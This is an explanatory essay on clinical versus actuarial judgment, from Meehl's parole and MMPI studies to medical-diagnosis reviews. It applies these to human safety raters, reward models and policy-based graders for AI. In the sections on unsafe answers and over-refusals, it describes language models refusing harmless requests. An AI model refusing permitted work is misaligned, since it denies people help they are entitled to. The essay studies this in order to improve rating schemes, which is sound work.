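# Clinical versus actuarial judgment and the exceptional-case problem for AI safety raters

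## What are clinical and actuarial judgment, and what does a safety rater do?

Clinical and actuarial judgment are two ways of drawing a conclusion from the facts of a case. In clinical judgment, a person weighs the facts informally. Actuarial judgment instead applies a formula or table based on the outcomes of earlier cases. Researchers have compared the two since the 1920s, on questions such as which prisoners will break parole and which students will earn good grades, and the formula has usually done at least as well as the expert. AI developers now face a similar choice when they train a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, because they need judgments about whether its answers are harmful. They can ask people for an overall impression, or they can have a second model score the answers against a written policy.

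### Two ways of combining facts

*Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, a 1989 article in *Science* by the psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl, illustrates the two methods with life insurance. An insurance agent who looks over an applicant's risk factors and forms an opinion about how long the applicant will live is using the clinical method. If the agent instead enters the same risk factors into a table that relates them to life expectancy, the method is actuarial. The two methods differ only in how the agent gets from the facts to the forecast.

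Despite its name, clinical judgment can be used in any profession. The word "clinical" stuck because Meehl, a clinical psychologist, opened the modern debate in 1954 with a book about prediction in his own field. In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) define the two kinds of prediction by how the data are combined, whatever their source. Their examples include bank loan officers who used clinical judgment on financial statements to try to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. By this definition, a psychiatrist who adds up points on a checklist and reads off a prognosis is not using clinical judgment.

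A method can be actuarial even if its data are soft and impressionistic. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock. Some of its 30 items were highly interpretive, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character, and its author set the weights by judgment. The method was actuarial because, once the staff had filled in the items, anyone who added up the score would get the same total.

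A mechanical rule is any fully specified procedure that always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Grove and Meehl include regression equations, plain tallies, actuarial tables and computer programs, even when they are not statistically optimal. An actuarial rule must also base its inputs and weights on observed relations with outcomes, so a computer program can be mechanical without being actuarial. The 1989 article mentions a program that responds to a certain answer on a psychological test by printing the phrase about dependency that a clinician would have written. This program is not actuarial because it only automates a clinical opinion.

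Rules of either kind depend on people for much of their information, so it helps to separate collecting information from combining it. Dawes and colleagues describe a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn of patients with Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer. Pathologists examined biopsy slides, rated each slide on nine features they thought relevant, and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' own nine ratings predicted survival modestly but significantly. The pathologists had evidently collected useful information from the slides but failed to combine it well in their overall ratings.

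The line between the two steps can be unclear, since nearly every input to a formula has first passed through someone's perception. Dawes and colleagues ask, but do not settle, whether a "gestalt characteristic", meaning an impression of the whole, is another input for a formula or already a clinical combination.

### What makes a comparison fair

Comparing a person with a rule requires a criterion, the outcome or standard used to decide whether a judgment is right or wrong. For parole, it might be whether the prisoner reoffends within a year. Meehl's book also set conditions for the comparison, and Dawes and colleagues regard two as the most important. The person and the rule should work from exactly the same data, and chance patterns in the sample used to develop the rule should not inflate its measured accuracy.

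When the person has more information than the rule and predicts better, the result is hard to interpret. In a 1989 study, a hospital specialist in critical care predicted better than a scoring system called APACHE-II, but the specialist had seen the patient, taken a history and done a physical examination. We can't tell from the study whether the specialist was better at combining facts or whether the examination revealed a sign that the scoring system would have used just as well if someone had entered it. If the person has extra information and still predicts worse, a lack of information can't be the reason. Grove and Meehl therefore included studies in their review in which one side's information was a subset of the other's. In most of those studies the person had everything the rule had and more, and in none did the rule have more than the person. They excluded studies in which the two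 sides judged different people, or in which clinicians could decline to judge doubtful cases while the formula had to make a prediction for everyone.

Requiring fresh cases guards against overfitting. The weights in a regression equation are chosen to fit the sample as closely as possible, and some of that fit is luck. Dawes and colleagues note that with *k* predictors and *n* cases, the squared multiple correlation (the share of the variation in outcomes that the equation accounts for) is about *k*/(*n* − 1) by chance alone. With ten worthless predictors and 51 cases, that is 10/50, so the equation would seem to explain a fifth of the variation but would be useless for predicting new cases.

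*Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* excerpts Meehl's description of a study in which this shrinkage occurred. Skilled readers of case files rated various factors in clients' first interviews, and a crude index built from the ratings correlated .62 with the clients' later progress. On 47 new cases the correlation fell to .52, which is a better estimate of the index's accuracy. When the same readers predicted progress directly from their overall impression of the interviews, their predictions had no validity and did not agree with one another. Researchers can also avoid shrinkage by fixing equal weights in advance or by using a very large sample. The sociologist Ernest Burgess did both in 1928, when he simply counted favorable and unfavorable factors, 21 in all, for 3,000 parolees in Illinois.

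### From a rating to a trained model

Ratings of AI answers have a more direct effect than most expert forecasts because they change the model being rated. Developers have people or other models judge some of the many answers a language model can give to a request. They then turn the judgments into a numerical score and adjust the model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes high-scoring answers more likely.

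*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected comparisons from human raters. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and saw two responses at each turn. Some asked for ordinary help and chose the more helpful response. Others tried to provoke bad behavior, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* response. The main early batch held about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm.

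No company can have a person read every answer a model produces in training, so Bai and colleagues used the comparisons to train a reward model, which they call a preference model. It takes a conversation and a response and returns a single score. If two responses' scores differ by Δ, the predicted probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). This is 50% for a gap of 0, about 73% for a gap of 1, and about 88% for a gap of 2. They then trained the language model to produce responses with higher scores.

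The crowdworkers in this project were holistic harmlessness raters, who judge how harmful a response is as a whole instead of scoring it rule by rule. Bai and colleagues deliberately let the workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves, reasoning that human feedback has the greatest advantage where people can easily make a judgment but the intuitions behind it are hard to formalize. This is close to the traditional argument for clinical judgment. However, it made the ratings less consistent. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

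Written policies came in partly as a response to such problems. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, working at OpenAI, warn that raters with vague instructions fall back on personal biases. In one of their experiments, some raters judging replies to requests about self-harm favored those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. Their alternative starts from two documents. A content policy defines which requests count as unsafe, and a behavior policy lays down how the model should respond to each kind. From these the researchers drew up short yes-or-no statements about a response, such as whether it contains an apology, refuses, or criticizes the user's morals. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and a linear formula adds the estimates up:

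total reward = helpfulness score + *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + … + *w*ₙφₙ

Each φ is a feature of the response, usually one of those probabilities, and each *w* is its weight. The total serves directly as the reward, with no separate reward model for safety. As in Burgess's method, a fixed formula combines the facts, which here the language model collects. Mu and colleagues divided the work this way because they had observed that language models are more accurate when they answer narrow questions than when they rate a response against a whole long policy. The rule is mechanical but not actuarial, because the researchers fitted the weights to rankings they had derived from the policy itself, not to records of which answers had led to harm.

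A policy-conditioned grader is a model, usually a language model, that is given a written safety policy and scores a response against it. Many are simpler than the system of Mu and colleagues. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reproduces the complete instructions for one. The grader receives a one-sentence policy listing content to refuse (malware, fraud, extremist propaganda and so on), a scale, the user's request and the response. It must return a one-sentence reason and a whole number from 0 to 5, where 5 is a clear refusal and 1 is step-by-step help with something harmful. The language model both collects the information and combines it into a score, and nobody has written down how it combines it. Such a grader is a mechanical rule only to the extent that the same inputs always produce the same score, and they may not if the model picks its words partly at random.

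Some methods fall between clinical and actuarial judgment. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model, instead of a human rater, compares two responses using a written list of principles. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a reward model that takes the policy as an input.

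### Unsafe answers and over-refusals

A safety-trained model can fail by giving an unsafe answer, one that helps somebody do harm. It can also fail by over-refusal, which means declining a request it should have answered, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a process. The model learns to refuse too much if raters keep marking harmless answers as harmful, and it learns to give unsafe answers if they overlook real dangers.

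There is some evidence of a tradeoff between helpfulness and caution. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful response, and that the reverse also held. But *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 language models, found almost no correlation between a model's rate of over-refusal and its rate of harmful compliance (*r* = −0.03). One model, Airavata, refused about 41% of the harmless requests and still complied with about 12% of the harmful ones. The 21 models differ in many ways besides caution, so the result does not prove that a developer could reduce one error without increasing the other. Still, a high refusal rate is no evidence of safety, so a rating scheme has to track both errors.

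The 0-to-5 scale above cannot do so by itself because it has no natural score for a full answer to a harmless question, so developers often add another score. For harmless requests, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages two scores, one from a reward model that favors helpful answers and one from a language model used to detect refusals.

### One request, judged twice

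OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a summary for general readers, describes a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project, or trying to build explosives. Suppose a model has produced three candidate answers: one that gives exact electrical figures, one that flatly refuses, and one that withholds the figures but explains which safety standards apply and where a licensed operator would find the data.

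A holistic rater might be shown the exact figures beside the flat refusal and asked which is more harmful, with no instructions on what to weigh. Two raters can then disagree even though both are doing what the task asks. One thinks of a hobbyist and finds nothing wrong with the figures, while the other thinks of a detonator and judges them harmful.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's summary, shows how a grader would do this. Under the policy on wrongdoing, the test is whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. Exact, usable instructions fail even if this particular user is probably harmless, and general information passes. One model scores safety against the policy and another scores helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two scores, so unsafe answers and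 unhelpful refusals are both penalized. With invented numbers, the exact figures might score 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and the flat refusal 0.1 and 1.0, so each would earn 0.1. The general guidance, at 0.6 and 1.0, would earn 0.6.

The grader applies one test to every such request, and people who dislike the result can read the policy and argue for a change. But the policy covers only the situations its writers thought of. Suppose the user has mentioned that a lit firework failed to go off and that children are standing next to it. A human rater would probably see at once that a vague answer is now the dangerous one. Psychologists call this a broken-leg case, meaning one in which a rare fact outside the rule reverses the rule's answer. Raters can respond to the children because they are free to use their own judgment, but that freedom also let raters reward the wrong hotline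 number.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues that expert ratings remain the standard for assessing language models' ratings on normative questions, including safety. If so, it is unclear how anyone would discover that the expert was wrong. Developers must also decide, each time a rater and a grader disagree, whether to keep the grader's score or allow an override, in which the rater's answer replaces the grader's in that case.

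## How often do mechanical rules beat experts, and by how much?

In the largest review of studies comparing mechanical rules with experts, the rule clearly beat the expert in a little under half of the studies and roughly tied in nearly all the others. The expert clearly won in about one study in seventeen. On average, the rule was about 10% more accurate. Most of this evidence concerns human behavior and mental health, and a later review of medical diagnosis was much less favorable to rules.

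### The early contests

The earliest comparison Grove and Meehl know of is Burgess's 1928 parole study. Burgess scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, including age, type of offense and whether the man had held a job. The totals separated the men very well at the extremes. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favorable factors committed another crime, while 19 of the 25 with fewer than five did.

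Prison psychiatrists had also sorted the men into likely violators, unlikely violators and uncertain cases. Recht reports that two of them were right 85% and 80% of the time when they expected a man to keep his parole, and 30% and 51% of the time when they expected a violation. Burgess predicted success for men with at least ten favorable factors, and was right 86% of the time when he predicted success and 51% when he predicted a violation. His tally did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction. It also covered every man, whereas the psychiatrists' percentages leave out the men they marked uncertain.

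Grove and Meehl's account differs a little from Recht's. They count three psychiatrists, who predicted success slightly better than the tally did and failure much worse. The samples may explain the discrepancy, since Burgess had 1,000 men from each of three prisons and Recht describes only 1,000 in all. Grove and Meehl add that the psychiatrists had all 21 factors available. In both accounts, the psychiatrists did no better overall than the tally.

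In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin made a similar comparison for predictions of college grades. His equation used two facts about each freshman, an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counselors had both of these, plus further tests, a personality inventory, an interview, and an eight-page form that covered topics like hobbies and whether the student had a quiet place to study. The counselors and the equation were about equally accurate for women, but the equation accounted for 8% more of the variation in men's grades.

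The gap was much wider for the 30-item schizophrenia scale of 1941. Grove and Meehl reproduce its results for five degrees of improvement after electroshock, from full remission to no improvement. Combined across all 343 patients, these results show that the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%. The scale was least accurate for the "slightly improved" patients, at 46%, compared with 34% for the psychiatrists. The comparison was probably biased in the psychiatrists' favor, because a staff meeting also decided how each patient had turned out, and the staff's earlier prognoses may have influenced that decision.

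When Meehl reviewed the field in 1954, he found about 20 such studies. He counted one as a win for the clinicians, but a critic showed the next year that its statistics were inflated and that it should have counted as a tie. With that correction, the statistical method had equaled or beaten clinical judgment in every study.

### Goldberg's rule against 29 judges

Many of the early studies gave the two sides different information, or let the experts skip hard cases. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg ran a cleaner contest in the 1960s, which Dawes and colleagues describe in their 1989 article. It used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, or MMPI, a long questionnaire that yields a profile of scores on a set of scales. Clinicians often used these profiles to tell whether a patient was psychotic, meaning out of touch with reality, or neurotic, a label of the time for less severe conditions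 such as chronic anxiety. Goldberg's rule for the same task was a sum of five scales:

L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt

The scales are lie, paranoia, schizophrenia, hysteria and psychasthenia (roughly, obsessive worry). The rule classifies a patient as psychotic if the total is 45 or more, and as neurotic if it is lower. Suppose a patient scores 50, 70 and 75 on the first three scales and 65 and 70 on the last two. The total is 195 − 135 = 60, so the rule classifies the patient as psychotic.

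Goldberg applied the rule to 861 new profiles and had 29 judges, some of them beginners with the test and others experienced psychologists, classify the same profiles. The rule was right 70% of the time, compared with 62% for the average judge and 67% for the best.

The judges had the same profiles as the rule, so a difference in information can't explain the result. The rule beat the average judge by a fairly small margin of eight percentage points, or about 69 of the 861 patients, which would remove about a fifth of the average judge's errors. The best judge was only three points behind the rule, but a hospital would need a long record of scored cases to identify its best judge. The rule was still wrong for about 30% of patients, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

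### The meta-analysis of 136 studies

The result of a single comparison could be due to the particular test, patients or judges. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by William Grove, David Zald and colleagues (2000), covers 136 studies. These were all the studies they could find that were published in English since the 1920s, predicted human behavior or health, and measured the accuracy of at least one human judgment and one mechanical prediction. The judges ranged from people with no experience to medical subspecialists, and the rules ranged from a cutoff on one variable to early artificial intelligence.

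Grove and Meehl describe the method in their 1996 preview of the results. The 136 studies contained 617 comparisons because many tested several judges or rules. Counting every comparison would have given a few large studies most of the influence, so the researchers used the median difference from each study.

The studies also reported accuracy in different forms, some as percentages and some as correlations. For a percentage, the researchers used the arcsine transformation, which can be written φ = arcsin √*p*, where *p* is the proportion correct. They called a study decisive if the two methods differed by at least 0.1 on the transformed scale. Grove and Meehl give the example of a clinician who is right 50% of the time and a rule that is right 60% of the time:

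arcsin √0.60 − arcsin √0.50 = 0.886 − 0.785 ≈ 0.10

Near the top of the accuracy range, a rule needs a smaller lead in percentage points to count as decisively better. A rule at about 95% would decisively beat a clinician at 90%. For correlations, which run from 0 for a useless prediction to 1 for a perfect one, a rule at .57 would decisively beat a clinician at .50. Grove and Meehl admit that the threshold of 0.1 is somewhat arbitrary, but they wanted to count only differences that might matter in practice. Recht's summary puts the threshold at about five percentage points, which is right only for methods that are already very accurate.

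By this standard, 63 studies clearly favored the rule, 65 came out about equal, and 8 clearly favored the clinician. (The 1996 preview had 64, 64 and 8.) On average, mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate. The counts depend somewhat on the method of analysis. Across the versions Grove and colleagues tried, the rule won substantially in 33% to 47% of studies and the clinician in 6% to 16%.

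### What the spread of results means

Formulas beat experts by a margin large enough to count in just under half of the 136 studies. Ties were slightly more common, which is lost when people summarize this literature as "formulas beat experts."

Grove and Meehl think that ties should count for the rule because it is usually cheaper. This is reasonable when experts would otherwise spend hours on work that a clerk could do with a table, but less so when an expert has to see the person anyway. The clinicians also had extra information in most of the ties, as they did in a majority of the 136 studies, and Grove and Meehl suspect that this helped them match the rule.

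If the two methods were equally good and the decisive results were just luck, the chance of the 71 decisive studies splitting as lopsidedly as 63 to 8 would be far below one in a billion. Mechanical rules therefore have a real overall advantage, but clinicians could still be better at some kind of task. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find one, but the 8 studies that favored clinicians came from different fields and professions and had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attribute those 8 results to a mixture of sampling error and the clinicians' extra information.

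That explanation is plausible, though 8 studies are too few to rule out much. If clinicians had an advantage on some narrow class of cases, a study that averaged over all its cases could easily miss it. Studies that found a tie could miss it too. Suppose a rule and an expert each judge 70 of 100 patients correctly. If they are correct on the same 70, the expert adds nothing. But if each is correct on 15 patients whom the other gets wrong, a perfect way of choosing between them would get 85 right. The meta-analysis can't distinguish these situations, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to keep a human rater beside a grader.

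The clinicians' experience made little or no difference to how they compared with the rule, and years of professional training made none. The kind of rule mattered more, and weighted sums did best. Most of the apparent advantage of complicated rules, in which the effect of one variable depends on another, over simple ones came from Goldberg's study, which tested an enormous number of formulas on the MMPI. Without that study, the advantage shrank to about two percentage points.

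### Mental health, hiring and admissions

A later review by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) covered only predictions by mental health practitioners and found 67 studies from 56 years of research. In the most stringent subset, which yielded 48 effect sizes, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. Recht reports that 52% of these effect sizes favored the statistical method, 38% showed about equal accuracy and 10% favored the clinician. The proportions are close to those of Grove and colleagues, which is partly to be expected, since the two reviews cover overlapping literatures and must share studies. Ægisdóttir and colleagues also found that the size of the advantage varied with the type of prediction, the setting and the amount of information available to each side.

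Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, studied decisions by employers and universities, which typically have test scores, interviews and records for each applicant and must combine them into one decision. They found 17 studies with 25 separate samples. The people making the predictions were experts who knew the jobs and organizations in question. They had all the information the formula had, and in many samples they had more. The average correlations between prediction and outcome were as follows.

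| Outcome | Formula | People |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Results in job training | .31 | .16 |
| College or graduate grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | .47 | .46 |

The gap for job performance is much larger than Grove and colleagues' average would suggest. Kuncel and colleagues describe it as an improvement in prediction of more than 50%, from a correlation of .28 for expert judgment to .44 for mechanical rules. They estimate that an employer who hires three in ten applicants and combines their data by judgment loses about a quarter of the benefit of having a selection system.

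These figures may overstate the formulas' advantage because many of the formulas were regression equations, which easily overfit small samples. In one sample of 35 workers, the equation's predictions correlated .78 with job performance, while the assessors' judgments correlated .35. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for overfitting in two ways. The table uses the more generous correction, which estimates how well the formula would do if an organization kept refining its weights. The stricter one estimates how well the existing weights would do on the next batch of applicants. Under the stricter correction, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though human judgment did not do better than the formula on either.

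Before any correction, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a 1964 study of 38 students in which faculty ratings correlated .74 with later achievement and the formula .54. The faculty had an additional measure of the students' achievement that the formula lacked. With so few students, chance could also have produced much of the difference.

### Why medical diagnosis looks different

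In *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015) reviewed rules for diagnosing 13 conditions, such as blood clots in the lung, broken ankles and strep throat. They concluded that the rules were rarely superior to doctors, which seems to contradict all this.

The review included only studies that tested a statistically derived rule on a different population from the one used to develop it. The rule and the doctor had to judge the same real patients at about the same stage, and an objective test had to establish which patients were ill. Thirty-one studies, with 46 comparisons, met these criteria.

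Sanders and colleagues also kept two kinds of error apart. A doctor or a rule can clear a patient who is in fact ill, which is a missed diagnosis. It can also send a healthy patient for tests or treatment, which is a false alarm. The 46 comparisons came out like this:

- In 36, the doctor and the rule missed similar proportions of diagnoses. In 9 of these the rule raised fewer false alarms.
- In 8, the rule missed more diagnoses. In 2 of these it made up for this with fewer false alarms.
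- In 2, the rule missed fewer diagnoses but raised more false alarms.

The rule did not do better on both counts in any comparison. Sanders and colleagues think the differences mostly reflect where each side draws the line between ill and well. A doctor afraid of missing a clot will order a scan at the slightest suspicion, and so will miss few clots but scan many healthy people. Another doctor, equally good at telling who is ill, may wait for stronger signs, and so miss more clots but scan fewer healthy people.

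The studies of lung clots show how much the cutoff can matter. In the table, "cleared" means classified as not having a clot.

| Patients | Method | Clots caught | Patients cleared | Cleared patients who had a clot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,138 | Doctors, estimated risk under 15% | 71% | 67% | 3.0% |
| 8,138 | PERC rule, no warning sign present | 96% | 24% | 1.3% |
| 607 | Doctors' judgment | 54% | 73% | 6.3% |
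| 607 | Wells score, under 2 | 79% | 54% | 4.0% |
| 607 | Wells score, 4 or less | 59% | 74% | 5.5% |

The PERC rule, a checklist of warning signs, caught far more clots than the doctors did because it cleared only a quarter of the patients. A hospital that followed it would test most of the people who came in. This evidence doesn't establish that the rule is either better or worse than the doctors.

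The smaller group of patients is more informative because the researchers tried two cutoffs for the Wells score, a points system for the same diagnosis. With the low cutoff, the score looked far more cautious than the doctors. With the higher cutoff, the score and the doctors performed almost the same. The score cleared nearly the same share of patients as the doctors did and caught 59% of clots against their 54%, a difference of about three of the 61 patients who had a clot.

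The right cutoff depends on how bad each error is. Let *M* be the harm of missing a clot and *T* the harm of testing someone needlessly. If a patient's probability of having a clot is *p*, testing is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*T*, which means when

*p* > *T* / (*T* + *M*)

A cutoff of 15% is therefore right if a miss is a little under six times as bad as a needless test. Someone who thinks a miss is twenty times as bad should test anyone whose risk is above about 5%. Data on who had a clot cannot determine how much worse a miss is than a needless test.

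Comparing safety raters with graders raises the same problem. If a grader lets through fewer unsafe answers than the raters do but penalizes harmless ones more often, it may just be stricter. To find out whether it is better at telling unsafe answers from harmless ones, a developer would have to adjust its cutoff until one error rate matched the raters' and then compare the other.

### Can both reviews be right?

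Sanders and colleagues' results agree with Grove and colleagues' more than their conclusions suggest. Most of the 46 diagnostic comparisons were close to ties, and nearly half of Grove and colleagues' studies were ties. The main difference is how often the rule clearly won. If the 9 comparisons where the rule had similar misses and fewer false alarms count as wins, the rules won about 20% of the time, compared with 46% in Grove and colleagues' larger review.

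The scoring explains part of this. Grove and colleagues reduced each study to one number for accuracy, so a rule could win by making fewer total errors even if it missed more diagnoses. Sanders and colleagues would call that result a trade-off. For a disease that can kill, Sanders and colleagues' scoring is more useful to a doctor, but it also makes it harder for either rules or experts to win clearly.

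The doctors in the diagnostic studies also had advantages over the rule. They had examined the patient in person, while the rule used a handful of recorded facts. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, the study had them collect data in a structured way before or while they formed their opinion, which may have made them more systematic than usual. That data could include the items in the rule. In another 5, they could see the rule's result and depart from it, so those comparisons did not test the doctor's judgment independently of the rule. If doctors with more information only tie with the rule, the rule may still be the better method of combining facts. But a tie gives a hospital that already has doctors available a good reason to keep its current practice.

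Not every bias favored the doctors. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. Researchers had often applied the rule afterwards to patients' records, and it was unclear whether they already knew who had been ill. If they did, the results may overstate the rule's accuracy.

The two reviews also covered different tasks. Parole and admissions decisions involve predicting outcomes months or years away, which depend in large part on events that haven't happened yet. A doctor checking for a broken ankle is judging an injury that already exists. Direct examination seems likely to help more with the second kind of task, although neither review tested this. Judging whether an AI response is harmful involves both kinds, because the rater can read the response, but any harm comes later and depends on what the user does with it.

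### Physicians and AI in 2025 and 2026

The rules in all these reviews were simple by current standards, and most could be worked out with a pencil. In June 2025 Microsoft announced results for a very different system, the AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses and argue over them like a panel of consultants. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

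Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the contest was unfair to the physicians. There were only 21, all generalists, and they scored 20%. They could not use textbooks or consult colleagues, which doctors routinely do when a case puzzles them.

A newer version of the comparison, published in *Science* in October 2026, partly addressed this objection. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the system was 83% accurate on the journal cases, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. Physicians without references scored 22%, according to *Better than Doctors* (Park, 2026), a report for the Korean news site iNews24. Textbooks and internet searches therefore helped physicians considerably but closed less than a quarter of their gap with the system. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the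 physicians 47%.

These margins, 47 and 33 percentage points, are several times the usual difference between a formula and an expert, but they don't measure quite the same thing. In Goldberg's study, everyone worked from a finished profile. In Microsoft's simulations, the system and the physicians each had to decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order before naming the disease. A physician who never ordered the decisive test would have failed however well they reasoned from the results they had. The system was better at the whole job, but the figures don't show how much of its advantage came from gathering information and how much from combining it.

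That hardly matters for diagnosis, since doctors have to do both, but it matters more when applying the result elsewhere. A safety rater and a grader usually read the same finished conversation, and neither can ask the user a question, so their situation is closer to that of Goldberg's judges than to that of Microsoft's physicians.

The system also does well on a kind of question that Meehl didn't claim for statistics. Recht explains that Meehl limited his argument to questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will break parole, and thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended ones. Naming a rare disease from a patient's first complaint is much closer to an open-ended question, and in the *Science* results generalist physicians are far worse at it than the system. It would be a stretch to count this as another win for mechanical rules in the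 old sense, though, because nobody wrote down the weights that the system gives to a fever or a rash.

Cost is another difference from the older studies. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), the system weighs the expected value of each test against its price, and it chose tests with lower estimated costs in the simulations. This makes the result harder to dismiss as a matter of thresholds, because a system that reached more correct diagnoses merely by testing for everything would have cost more.

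The choice of physicians for the comparison remains a weakness. Park cites a criticism by the technology site TechCrunch that they were internists and general practitioners, while a real hospital would refer such difficult cases to specialists or a team. The patients were also simulated, so they couldn't show a doctor anything that wasn't in the case file. Microsoft has begun a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to test the system on real patients in the emergency department and elsewhere in the hospital.

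## Why do rules win, and is the contest fair?

Burgess's tally of 21 yes-or-no factors predicted about as well as prison psychiatrists who had the same facts, so sophisticated mathematics can't explain why rules win. Most psychologists have looked for the cause in the human judges, who apply their own standards inconsistently and seldom learn when they were wrong. Recht, a computer scientist, argues that the way researchers score the comparison makes it almost inevitable that rules will win.

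### Inconsistent judges

People who rate the same file twice often give it different ratings. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, blames boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction. This variation has nothing to do with the patient, so it can only make the ratings less accurate.

To see how much it costs, suppose a judge has a policy, meaning a settled way of weighing the facts, and that ratings which followed it exactly would correlate .50 with the outcome. The judge's actual rating on a given day is the policy's rating plus a random error. Reliability is the correlation between two sets of ratings that the judge gives to the same cases. If it is .64, the policy accounts for 64% of the variation in the ratings and the rest is noise. Accuracy shrinks with the square root of reliability:

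actual accuracy = .50 × √.64 = .50 × .8 = .40

The policy would account for 25% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 16% for the judge's ratings, so inconsistency has removed more than a third of the policy's predictive value.

Goldberg uses the same two accuracies in an example about a psychologist at a suicide prevention center, who only occasionally learns what happened to a caller. The center knows too few outcomes to fit an actuarial rule, but it can fit an equation to the psychologist's own ratings and use that equation in the psychologist's place.

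Goldberg tested this idea on the 29 judges whom his five-scale rule had beaten. For each judge, he fitted a regression that predicted the judge's ratings from the 11 scores in an MMPI profile, without using the patients' diagnoses. The weights describe how much each scale usually affected that judge's ratings, so the equation gives every profile the rating the judge would typically give it.

Of the 29 models, 25 predicted the diagnoses better than the judges they imitated. The gain was small, with the average correlation rising from .28 to .31, but most of it remained on new profiles. When Goldberg fitted the models to a seventh of the profiles and tested them on the rest, 79% still predicted better than their judges, and no judge was much better than his or her model.

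A linear model throws away more than noise, however. A clinician may correctly see that a high score on one scale matters only when another is low, and a weighted sum can't reproduce that insight. Goldberg sets the gain against the loss in an equation, given here with simplified symbols:

model's accuracy − judge's accuracy = *G* × *E* × (1 − *J*) − *C* × √(1 − *E*²) × √(1 − *J*²)

For the typical judge, the best possible weighted sum of the scales correlated .46 with the diagnoses (*E*), and the judge's model correlated .77 with the judge's ratings (*J*). The two weighted sums correlated .68 with each other (*G*), and the parts of the diagnoses and ratings they left unexplained correlated .08 (*C*). Removing the part of the ratings that the model couldn't reproduce therefore raised the correlation with the diagnoses by about .07, but some of that part was real skill, and losing it lowered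 the correlation by a little under .05. The difference is roughly the .03 that Goldberg observed.

Averaging many judges removes noise without discarding this skill, but it requires all of them to judge every patient. The average of all 29 ratings correlated .35 with the diagnosis, better than the typical judge or the typical model. Replacing the average with a model of it lowered the correlation to .33, because the errors of 29 people largely cancel out and left little noise for a model to remove.

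A reward model fitted to safety raters' comparisons is also a model of its judges, though a far more complicated one. It should smooth out their random errors, but it will reproduce any mistake they share. Goldberg quotes a similar warning from a 1965 book on personnel decisions by the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser.

When Dawes wrote *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he knew of only one published exception to Goldberg's result. In a 1976 study, 43 loan officers tried to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, compared with 72% for the models of their judgments. Goldberg then found that many of the financial ratios were badly skewed. After he rescaled them, 72% of the models beat the officers they imitated, so the exception depended on how the researchers had coded the inputs.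 A single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly, which was better than the officers' average.

### Why equal weights do so well

Dawes (1972) rejected the natural explanation for these results, which he had argued for in 1971. On that explanation, experts have good policies but carry them out badly, so a model would keep the expertise and drop the lapses. "I was wrong," he wrote in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, a talk.

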